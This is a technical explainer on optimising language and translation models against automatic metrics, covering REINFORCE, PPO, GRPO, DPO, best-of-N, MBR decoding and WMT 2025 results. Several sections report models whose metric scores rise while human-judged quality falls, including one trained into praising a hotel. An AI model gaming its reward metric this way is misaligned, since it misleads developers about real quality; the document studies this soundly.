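Longer texts add another kind of noise. Suppose the model also ends its answer with a full stop or an exclamation mark, each with probability 0.5, and the reward does not depend on punctuation, so the true gradient for the punctuation is zero. With a baseline of 0.6, each sample still moves the logit of the full stop by 0.2 or 0.3 in a random direction, because the reward for the word before the mark is also applied to the mark. The variance of this estimate is 0.06, about six times that of the estimate for the word that affects the reward.

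Averaging over 100 samples reduces the typical error for the punctuation to about 0.024, a tenth of the true gradient for "yes". A real text has hundreds of tokens, most of which hardly affect its score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the policy gradient "easy to write down, but hard to estimate with low variance". One remedy it covers is reward-to-go, which credits a choice only with the rewards that come after it. Reward-to-go doesn't help when the only reward is a single score at the end, because every token is still credited with that score.

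The model's starting point matters as much as the estimator. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to work from a randomly initialised model, which had to produce good texts by chance while choosing each word from about 10,000. After ordinary training, one of their models was typically choosing among about 50. They therefore began with ordinary training, then used REINFORCE for only the last two or three words of each text, and gradually extended it towards the beginning. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the estimator's noise is much less of a practical problem with large pretrained models, which already concentrate their probability on a few sensible tokens at each step.

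### Minimum risk training

Another way to reduce noise is to compare many translations of the same sentence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) introduced this method for neural translation in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. For each source sentence, they sample up to 100 candidates and add the reference. Each candidate y gets a loss Δ(y), such as its BLEU score with a minus sign in front. Training then minimises the average loss, called the risk:

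risk = Σ Q(y) Δ(y), with Q(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α.

P is the model's probability for a candidate, and both sums run only over the candidates in the set. Differentiating the risk gives

∇risk = α Σ Q(y) (Δ(y) − risk) ∇log P(y).

The risk thus serves as the baseline. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. If their weights Q are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk, which is the weighted average of the losses, is −0.50. The first candidate is better than this average, so training makes it more likely, and it makes the second less likely. The third is exactly average and contributes nothing to the gradient. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk would fall to −0.83.

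The exponent α keeps one candidate from dominating. The probabilities of whole sentences can differ by many orders of magnitude, so with α = 1 nearly all the weight might go to a single candidate. Shen and colleagues got the best results at α = 0.005, where a candidate ten billion times as probable as another gets only 1.12 times the weight. BLEU scores were far worse at α = 0.1. Because α flattens the weights, the training objective is no longer the average score of the texts the model would write.

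Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used the same method with BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT and several other metrics, without differentiating any of them. They generated the candidates with beam search, keeping the 12 most promising partial translations at each step. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the model learns only from translations to which it already assigns high probability. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation* (2026) also uses the method, because the quality of a complete report matters more than each token's match with a reference.

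Comparing many candidates reduces noise but does little to identify which tokens affected the score, because training raises or lowers the probability of all of a candidate's tokens together. The effect of a word such as "not" emerges only gradually, through comparisons between candidates that contain it and candidates that don't.

### PPO and the KL penalty

The policy gradient formula is valid only for texts sampled from the current model, so strictly speaking each batch of texts is good for one update. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, reuses a batch for several updates and limits how far they can go. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI described it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token, PPO maximises

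min(ρ a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) a).

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the program sampled the text. The advantage, a, estimates how much better the token was than expected, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose a token's probability was 0.10 and ε = 0.2. If its advantage is positive, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. If its advantage is negative, lowering its probability below 0.08 has no further benefit. Because the formula takes the minimum, the limit applies only in these directions. If an update has moved the probability the wrong way, the gradient that would correct it is kept in full.

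Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 was the best result. The method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The limit seems to matter less for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

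#### A value network to assign credit

PPO computes advantages with a second network, the value network, which reads a partial text and predicts the reward still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.7 after "the patient should" and 0.2 once the model has written "take", and the finished translation does score 0.2. A parameter λ determines how PPO uses these predictions:

- With λ = 0, the advantage of a token is the change in the prediction when the model adds that token. "Take" gets −0.5 and the other words get about 0.
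- With λ = 1, it is the final score minus the prediction just before the token. "Take" again gets −0.5, but so do the three harmless words before it, if the prediction was 0.7 from the start.

A low λ would thus solve the credit problem if the value network were accurate, but the network has to learn its predictions from final scores, and its mistakes directly affect the gradient. When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ, rewards were highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased, which suggests that in their setting the extra noise from a high λ did less harm than the network's wrong predictions.

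#### Staying close to the starting model

Clipping limits each round of updates, but many small rounds can still take the policy far from where it began. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL divergence is the average, over texts sampled from the policy, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the starting model's probability. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In PPO, each token pays its own share,

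−β log(policy's probability / starting model's probability),

and the last token also receives the score. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 where the starting model gave it 0.1, and β is 0.05, the token pays 0.08. This is the only part of the reward that differs from token to token, and it concerns distance from the starting model, not quality.

In the two-token example, training without a penalty pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1. With a penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.6 to 0.92 if β = 0.5, or to 0.80 if β = 1. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the preference model was trained on, but does not correct the preference model's errors on such text.

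PPO also needs a lot of memory, because the policy, the starting model, the preference model and the value network may all have to be loaded at once.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without the value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems, partly because the value network is usually about as large as the policy, and partly because a single score at the end is a poor basis for predictions at every token. GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt, scores them, and gives every token of output i the advantage

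a_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO then maximises PPO's clipped expression minus β times an estimate of the KL divergence, averaged over the tokens of each output and then over the outputs. The KL penalty is therefore separate from the reward. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question and β = 0.04.

If four translations score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Adding the same amount to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged, which suits preference models because only the differences between their scores are meaningful.

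Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of making small differences in score count as much as large ones. Scores of 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 give the same four advantages as scores ten times as far apart, though a metric's ranking is least likely to match people's when scores are this close. GRPO also averages over the tokens of each output, so a token in a bad answer of 400 tokens is penalized a quarter as much as one in an equally bad answer of 100.

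Ahmadian and colleagues advocate a simpler related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out. It subtracts a baseline from each output's reward, the average reward of the other outputs, and does not divide by the standard deviation. It also treats the whole text as a single choice. In the first example, the translation that scores 0.9 gets an advantage of 0.4 because the others average 0.5.

Translation researchers also use GRPO. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 8 translations per sentence, a KL weight of 0.01 and a single reward for each translation. Some developers drop the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics problems whose answers are checked by a program. Such a program leaves less room for over-optimisation than a learned score does.

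GRPO reduces noise by comparing outputs, but in its basic form it gives every token in an output the same advantage. DeepSeekMath also tested a version with a reward after each step of a solution, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised rewards for the current and later steps. This worked better than a single reward at the end. However, steps would be harder to identify in a summary or a translation than in a mathematical solution, which divides naturally into steps that a model can judge one by one.

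### Smooth substitutes for the score

Some researchers have tried to restore the chain of derivatives that sampling breaks, so that they can use ordinary gradients. For BLEU, they replace counts with expected counts. If the model gives "not" a probability of 0.3 at one position and "take" 0.9 at the next, the expected count of "not take" there is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The expected count rises smoothly with either probability, and its derivatives show how much it would change with a small change in each.

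Zhukov, Golikov and Kretov (2017), in *Differentiable lower bound for expected BLEU score*, worked this out with BLEU's clipping included. Their formula gives a lower bound on the expected number of matches, so raising it should raise BLEU. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, including that no word occurs twice in the reference, which is false for the leaflet, where "the" occurs three times. When the model is certain of every word, the bound is exact for a single n-gram length but still loose for BLEU as a whole, which combines four lengths.

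In a small German–English experiment, training with the bound gave a BLEU score of 27.8, compared with 27.2 for REINFORCE and 26.6 for ordinary training. The advantage shrank when the model used beam search with a beam of five instead of taking the most likely word each time. On a larger dataset, ordinary training with beam search scored 19.2 and the bound 19.0.

#### Blended word vectors

BERTScore needs a different substitute, because it reads vectors. Jauregi Unanue and colleagues gave it an average of all the word vectors in the vocabulary, weighted by the translation model's probabilities:

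blended vector = Σ p(word) × vector(word).

If the model gives "drug" a probability of 0.6 and "medicine" 0.4, BERTScore receives the average of the two words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The model doesn't sample a word, so the gradient runs from the score back to every probability at every position. This addresses both the missing gradient and the problem of assigning credit to each token. However, the method works only if the translation model and BERTScore's language model share a vocabulary.

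A blend of two synonyms is probably harmless, but a blend of "take" and "avoid" stands for an instruction that no real sentence gives. BERTScore's language model learned from real words, so its output for such a vector is an extrapolation. The Gumbel-softmax makes the blends more like single words. It adds a random number g to the log probability of each word and computes

weight = e^((log p + g)/τ) / Σ e^((log p′ + g′)/τ).

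The temperature τ determines how much of the weight goes to the highest-scoring word. If the scores of two words differ by 0.5 after the random numbers are added, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at τ = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1, the value that Jauregi Unanue and colleagues used. The random numbers also allow training to explore words other than the most probable one.

The Gumbel-softmax was the best of the three variants in most cases, but the gains over ordinary training were at most 0.58 points in BLEU and 0.76 in BERTScore. On one validation set, the improvement peaked in the second pass through the data and had disappeared by the fourth. The models took the reference's words as input during this training, so exposure bias remained.

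Ranzato and colleagues had tried blending for that second problem. Their model took a weighted mixture of its own most likely words as input, but the loss was still computed word by word. On translation it reached 17.77 BLEU, practically the same as the 17.74 from ordinary training, while their gradual version of REINFORCE reached 20.73. Passing a gradient through the model's own word choices is of limited value if the loss does not measure what the developer cares about.

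### Rewards for single tokens

Some metrics locate errors instead of only scoring the text. xCOMET, a learned translation metric related to COMET, marks faulty stretches and labels them minor, major or critical. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned these labels into rewards in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. The model writes a full translation, xCOMET marks the errors, and each token receives a reward according to its label. Where the two models split words differently, all the pieces of a word receive the same reward. Training then follows REINFORCE or PPO, with a separate reward for each token:

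average of Σ r_t ∇log p(token t).

This still needs sampling, because a label shows that a word is wrong but not which word would be right.

The numbers assigned to the labels made a large difference. In an English–French experiment, Ramos and colleagues got the best results with 8 for a correct token, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one. These values gave a COMET-22 score of 87.17. The usual MQM penalties of 0, −1, −5 and −25 gave 85.97, no better than the 86.01 of a model with ordinary training only. Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the large jumps between the MQM penalties, which can destabilise training. Length may also be a factor, because longer translations can collect more reward when even wrong tokens earn some.

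COMET-22 and xCOMET are closely related, so human ratings are the better test. On 200 short segments from WMT's 2018 data, two professional translators rated translations from models trained with token rewards and with whole-sentence rewards about equally (66.9 and 66.8 from one translator, 56.1 and 57.6 from the other). On WMT's 2024 data, which included longer texts, models trained with token rewards scored 2.3 points higher on the 100-point scale, with clearer gains for longer texts. This fits the credit argument, since a single score is less informative about each token when it covers more tokens.

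Rewarding individual tokens requires a metric that can locate errors, and scoring partial translations with BLEU did not locate them. In the 2018 English–German test, this method gave slightly worse results than scoring whole sentences with BLEU. However, BLEU processed about 300 times as many tokens per second as xCOMET.

Omissions are hard to handle for any method that marks words in the output. Candidate A's error is a missing "not", and a missing word can't receive a reward, so the metric would have to mark "should take", although those two words are correct in themselves. Finer judgements can also be noisier. DeepSeekMath estimates that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a carefully annotated collection of judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions. It also notes that current training methods rely completely on the reward.

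### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, avoids sampling during training by dropping the separate score. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by e^(r/β) and rescales. Read backwards, this means that the policy's own probabilities reveal the reward it is best for:

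r(y) = β log(policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y) + a constant for the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Let d be the log of the ratio in this formula, with d⁺ for the text that people chose and d⁻ for the one they rejected. The preference model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

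loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−β(d⁺ − d⁻)))].

At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log probability of the chosen text by 2 and lowers that of the rejected text by 3. The difference between the log ratios is now 5, so the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

Both texts already exist, and their log probabilities are sums over tokens, so every token has an exact gradient, as in ordinary training. When two texts begin with the same words, the gradients for those words cancel, which solves part of the credit problem. If people chose "the patient should not take the drug" over "the patient should take the drug", the gradients for the first three words cancel, and training raises the probability of "not" and lowers that of "take" at the fourth position. The gradients for later words don't cancel,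 because those words follow different contexts. Training therefore makes "the drug" more likely after "the patient should not take" and less likely after "the patient should take", for no good reason.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected texts, so it can fall even while the chosen text becomes less likely, if the rejected text's likelihood falls faster. A metric can replace the human judges. Ramos and colleagues used xCOMET to build preference pairs for CPO, a more efficient variant of DPO.

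DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO and GRPO score new texts throughout training. DeepSeekMath tested the effect of fresh samples with a simpler method, ordinary training on a model's own solutions that reached the right answer. Solutions from the starting model and the current model worked about equally well at first, but later the current model's were clearly better. The likely reason, which also applies to DPO, is that a fixed set of texts contains fewer and fewer of the policy's current mistakes as the policy changes.

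## Choosing among sampled texts by score

A developer can also optimise a score without changing the model's weights, by sampling several texts for each prompt and keeping the one that scores best. This needs no gradient, so the scorer can be BLEU, a preference model or a commercial language model that the developer can only send prompts to.

### Best-of-N

The simplest version, best-of-N, has three steps:

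1. The model writes N texts for the same prompt, drawing tokens at random so that the texts differ.
2. A scorer gives each text a score.
3. The program returns the text with the highest score and discards the rest.

When choosing among sampled texts, only the order of their scores matters. With N = 16 samples, the model writes sixteen answers for each one that a user sees, so this method takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. Training takes a lot of compute once but adds none afterwards.

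More samples bring diminishing returns. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 texts scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 scores 2.51 above. If quality is also normally distributed and correlates with the score at 0.3, the chosen text is on average 0.53 standard deviations better than a random one with 16 samples and 0.75 better with 100. On these assumptions more samples always help on average, but they also make the output more likely to include extreme texts whose faults raise their scores.

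#### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Selection changes which texts users see, and KL divergence measures by how much. Suppose that no two samples are identical or tie. Let u be the share of the model's texts that score lower than text y. If y is among the samples, it wins when the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). There are N places in the sample where y could occur, so selection multiplies its probability by N u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning texts:

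KL = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u among winners).

That average is −1/N, which gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for divergences computed with natural logarithms). Doubling N adds at most 0.69 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound, since the true divergence can be lower when samples repeat or tie. With N = 16 and a reward for "yes", the model that answers "yes" with probability 0.6 will almost certainly output "yes", and the true divergence is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. More samples raise the bound but not the true divergence. The same paper extends the bound to choosing the best of N continuations one block of tokens at a time. The bound then grows with the number of blocks, reaching 7.3 nats for a text of four blocks with N = 16.

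### ROUGE and preference models under selection

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to test their summary scorers, reasoning that optimising a good metric should produce good texts. They sampled summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained only on human examples, and selected among them by ROUGE or one of three preference models. N went up to 2,048, a divergence of 6.6 nats by the formula. According to an appendix, they also sent labellers summaries selected with N from 8 (1.2 nats) to 512 (5.2 nats) to collect training data.

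Before any selection, ROUGE agreed with labellers on 57.7% of pairs of summaries from this model, the smaller of the two final preference models on 65.8% and the larger on 70.8%. Two labellers agreed with each other 68.6% of the time.

When the highest-scoring of N sampled summaries was chosen, quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with any of the preference models, and people liked the best summaries chosen by ROUGE substantially less often than the best chosen by the preference models. Past the peak, quality also fell much faster with ROUGE. This may be partly because a copy of the reference summary gets the highest possible ROUGE score, and labellers would prefer that copy to the reference only half the time.

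The experiment also shows that KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how hard someone has optimised a score. Best-of-N and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when they reached the same average score, but PPO had a larger KL divergence from the starting model.

### MBR decoding

Best-of-N needs a scorer that works without a reference, because nobody has yet translated the sentence that a user submits. MBR decoding makes reference-based metrics usable by treating the model's own samples as references:

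1. The model writes N translations of the same sentence.
2. A metric scores each translation against every other one, as if the other were the reference.
3. The program returns the translation with the highest average.

The samples represent the range of translations that might be correct, so the highest average corresponds to the lowest expected loss, or risk. Suppose a model has written four translations for the hospital leaflet, and the metric is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts.

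| Sampled translation | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. the patient should not take the drug before the operation | – | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 2. the patient should take the drug before the operation | 0.95 | – | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 3. the patient must not take the drug before surgery | 0.74 | 0.67 | – | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 4. before surgery patients must avoid this medicine | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.38 | – | 0.21 |

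The first translation, which is correct, wins, but the second, which reverses the instruction, is close behind. If the model had generated the second translation three times instead of once, it would have won by 0.75 to 0.74. MBR decoding favours whatever the samples have in common, so it cannot distinguish a frequent mistake from a frequent good translation unless the metric also uses the source text.

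The comparisons add up quickly. With 128 samples, MBR decoding needs 16,256 of them, while best-of-N with a quality estimation metric needs 128 scores.

### What selection does to the scores

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, tested MBR decoding with Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. For each segment of WMT's 2023 test sets, they sampled 20 candidates and selected by COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They then scored all the results against the human references. These are some of the averages for English–Chinese, where a lower MetricX score is better:

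| Selection by | chrF | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (greedy) | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| COMET-22 | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

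Selecting by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 72.89 to 74.33 and lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 39.14. Selecting by COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score by 1.16 points and lowered BLEU by more than 4. Selecting by chrF or BLEU hardly changed the scores, and selecting by BLEU did not improve the BLEU score over greedy decoding. Results were similar with 50 candidates and with a version of Tower-v2 ten times as large.

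The table can't show whether the translations chosen by BLEURT are better than the greedy ones, because the metrics disagree. Of the nine metrics that Pombal and colleagues computed, six, including BLEURT itself, scored BLEURT's choices higher, while chrF, BLEU and COMET-22 scored them lower. Normally, a COMET-22 lead of more than a point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is probably too high when COMET-22 was used to pick the translations.

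Metric interference arises when a metric influences a system's outputs and the same metric, or a related one, then evaluates them. The interference is direct if the metric selects outputs, and indirect if it shapes the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data. One experiment tested indirect interference by using each of three quality estimation metrics to select 80,000 sentence pairs from 10 million, then training a small model on each selection. Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data it had been used to select. Most metrics still scored filtered data above random data, so the disagreements between metrics were milder than with MBR decoding.

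Selecting texts by an LLM judge's ratings can also lower their scores on another metric. In a Chinese–English translation test, selecting by the judge Prometheus 2 raised its average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET-22 score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

#### Why a related metric does not solve the problem

The usual precaution is to select texts with one metric and evaluate them with another. This works only if the two metrics have different errors. Suppose each metric's score is the sum of true quality, an error that both metrics share and an error of its own, all independent and normal with the same spread. If a text selected with the first metric scores 3 points above average on that metric, its expected quality is 1 point above average, and each of the two errors accounts for another point. The second metric will then show a gain of 2 points on average, while a metric without the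 shared error would show the true gain of 1 point.

COMET-22 and BLEURT probably share errors, because both are neural networks trained on similar human ratings. Their scores for individual translations have a correlation of 0.75. In three of the four language pairs, selecting translations by either metric raised the average score on the other, but in English–Chinese, selecting by one slightly lowered the average score on the other.

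Pombal and colleagues looked for the distortion in individual translations. They compared greedy translations from the large and small versions of Tower-v2, which were produced without selection by any metric. COMET-22 and chrF agreed on which translation was better in more than 70% of cases. When they compared the small model's translations with and without selection by COMET-22, agreement fell to about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET-22 rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting by BLEURT distorted COMET-22 scores in the same direction, but less strongly.

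chrF is not a neutral yardstick, since it can penalise good paraphrases. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data. They compared a Tower-v2 entry that used COMET-22 for MBR decoding, and GPT-4, which did not, with four other systems that had not used the metric. For the same difference in human score, COMET-22 was more generous to Tower-v2 than to GPT-4. Automatic metrics had ranked that Tower-v2 entry first in all 11 language pairs of the competition, but the human evaluation did not.

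#### A correction

Pombal and colleagues propose a method called MintAdjust, which estimates what COMET-22 would have said without interference:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET-22 for selection.
2. Train a simple model, a random forest, to predict their COMET-22 scores from the scores of other metrics.
3. Apply it to the translations under suspicion, and use the predicted score in place of the real one.

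The method needs no human ratings. The metric scores it uses may still be biased, because metrics related to COMET-22 also give inflated scores, but combining several metrics should reduce the bias.

The correction improved soft pairwise accuracy only slightly. On pairs of 2024 systems that included Tower-v2, accuracy was 0.8277 with the ordinary COMET-22 score and 0.8278 with the correction. On the pairs that matched Tower-v2 with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correction raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685. A version with different inputs reached 0.866, but it was the best of many versions tried on the same data.

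Without correction, MetricX and xCOMET, which had not been used to select the translations, ranked these pairs no better than COMET-22 (0.822 and 0.820). chrF, which has much less in common with COMET-22, reached only 0.596, a much larger drop than the interference caused.

### Combining several metrics

If metrics make different mistakes, a developer can also combine them when selecting a text. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro and compared selecting with single metrics to selecting with groups of metrics. In their main method, each metric ranks the 128 samples, and the program keeps the one with the best average rank. Using ranks makes metrics with different scales comparable.

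Annotators then marked errors with MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, with one person scoring all the translations of a segment. The averages are penalties, so lower is better:

| Selection | MQM penalty |
| --- | --- |
| none (greedy) | 1.52 |
| MetricX, by MBR decoding | 1.59 |
| MetricX without a reference, by best-of-N | 1.77 |
| both forms of MetricX, one after the other | 1.53 |
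| a varied group of metrics, by average rank | 1.27 |
| a varied group, filtering to 32 samples before MBR decoding | 1.27 |

In human evaluation, selecting by either single metric did not improve on greedy decoding, and selecting by the reference-free form of MetricX made the translations significantly worse. Yet across 14 language pairs, selecting by reference-free MetricX raised the average scores from xCOMET, three versions of CometKiwi and ordinary MetricX. A developer who took the usual precaution of checking with any of these other metrics would have reported progress.

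The groups of varied metrics cut the penalty by about a sixth. Combining two forms of MetricX did not help, so the benefit seems to come more from the metrics' variety than from their number. Filtering first also reduces computation, because 32 samples need only 992 comparisons per metric.

One of the Chinese–English examples shows how combining metrics can avoid an error. A customer asks whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET selected a fluent translation in which the seller says the item is not in stock, which the source does not mention. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored this translation below the greedy one, and the combined ranking did not select it.

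The evaluation is limited because only one person rated each translation and all the translations came from one model. Annotators rated translations selected by COMET-22 alone in only two language pairs. Compared with greedy decoding, these translations had a lower penalty for English–German and a higher one for Chinese–English, but neither difference was significant.

### When selection improves translations

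Earlier experiments had been more favourable to single metrics. Kovacs and colleagues cite three studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred translations selected using neural metrics to those produced by greedy decoding. These findings give good reason to doubt that every gain on a neural metric is illusory.

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the models have changed. Older systems often wrote awkward sentences, so selecting with a metric that rewarded fluency could yield noticeably better ones. Gemini's greedy translations already had few fluency errors. In Chinese–English, selecting by MetricX reduced the fluency penalty from 0.42 to 0.28 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.72 to 2.57. The metric's weakness on accuracy outweighed the small gain in fluency. Kovacs and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts, explained the poor results,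 and found no clear pattern.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has run the old and new models through the same evaluation. If it is right, selecting texts by one metric helps as long as the metric detects the model's most common faults well.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

The 2025 competition between translation systems shows the effect on a larger scale. The organisers ranked all the systems with AutoRank to choose which ones annotators would evaluate. For most language pairs, AutoRank averages MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, then rescales the result so that the best system gets 1. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists these values alongside the human ranking.

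Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation. People placed it in a tie for first in two, English–Italian and English–Korean. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO on a reward with several components. According to Kocmi and colleagues, these included a larger version of AutoRank's xCOMET and the same judging prompt with a different language model. Other teams used metrics to select outputs:

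| Language pair | System | Use of metrics | AutoRank | Human rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | rewards | 1.0 | 8–12 |
| | In2x | MBR decoding | 2.3 | 9–16 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | only prompted | 2.5 | 2–4 |
| | Mistral Medium | only prompted | 5.5 | 2–5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | rewards | 1.0 | 11–16 |
| | Algharb | MBR decoding, quality estimation | 2.7 | 11–16 |
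| | GPT-4.1 | only prompted | 6.7 | 2 |
| English–Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | rewards | 1.0 | 2–4 |
| | Algharb | MBR decoding, quality estimation | 4.2 | 1 |
| | Claude 4 | only prompted | 7.2 | 2–5 |

The human ranks include the human translation as an entry. They are ranges where the scores did not separate systems significantly.

The Arabic result is extreme because systems tended to write standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. Annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* reports the scores from the parts of AutoRank. xCOMET missed the error, giving Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.388 and GPT-4.1 0.265. The judge based on GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, gave them 75.0 and 84.1, although it may have favoured its own translations. Optimising a metric that ignores dialect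 does not steer a system towards the right one, but systems that had not used metrics this way made the same mistake.

Elsewhere, the systems that relied on metrics often did well. Algharb, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, came first outright for English–Chinese, ahead of every large commercial model. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. AutoRank exaggerated their lead, but people still judged many of their translations good.

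Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters, competed in two forms. Comparing them gives a closer view of the effect of selection than comparing different systems, which can't isolate it. The organisers prompted the ordinary model, and a separate entry, CommandA-WMT, added preference training, reasoning and MBR decoding. Annotators scored both in seven language pairs for which AutoRank used its full set of metrics.

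| Language pair | Command A, AutoRank | CommandA-WMT, AutoRank | Command A, human score | CommandA-WMT, human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
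| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank scored CommandA-WMT above the ordinary model in all seven language pairs. Human raters also preferred it in five, though not significantly for Italian and Korean. They significantly preferred the ordinary model for Czech–German and Egyptian Arabic. Since CommandA-WMT also had extra training, these results do not show how much of the gain or loss came from selection.

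## Training a model on an automatic metric

Training can raise a metric's score much further than selection can. Best-of-N with 16 samples returns only texts the model already writes fairly often. Training changes the model, so a text it almost never wrote can become its usual output. The results range from better translations to a model that turned unrelated sentences into praise for a hotel.

### Early results with BLEU and ROUGE

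Researchers began to train neural translation models on BLEU around 2015. BLEU scores rose, but human ratings did not always improve with them. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a 2016 team reported that reinforcement learning (training on rewards) had raised its system's BLEU without a matching gain in human evaluation. In summarisation, Paulus, Xiong and Socher reported in 2017 that a model trained only on ROUGE scored well on ROUGE but wrote less readable summaries than a model with ordinary training. Combining the two kinds of training avoided this loss of readability. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) reports competitive results on three large translation tasks but describes the training as unstable.

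In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) doubted that the reward caused the gains. They simulated the last step of a translation model, the choice of one token out of 30,715, and gave every token the same reward of 1, so the reward contained no information about which token was better. After a single update, the probabilities had still, on average, become more concentrated on the tokens that the model already favoured.

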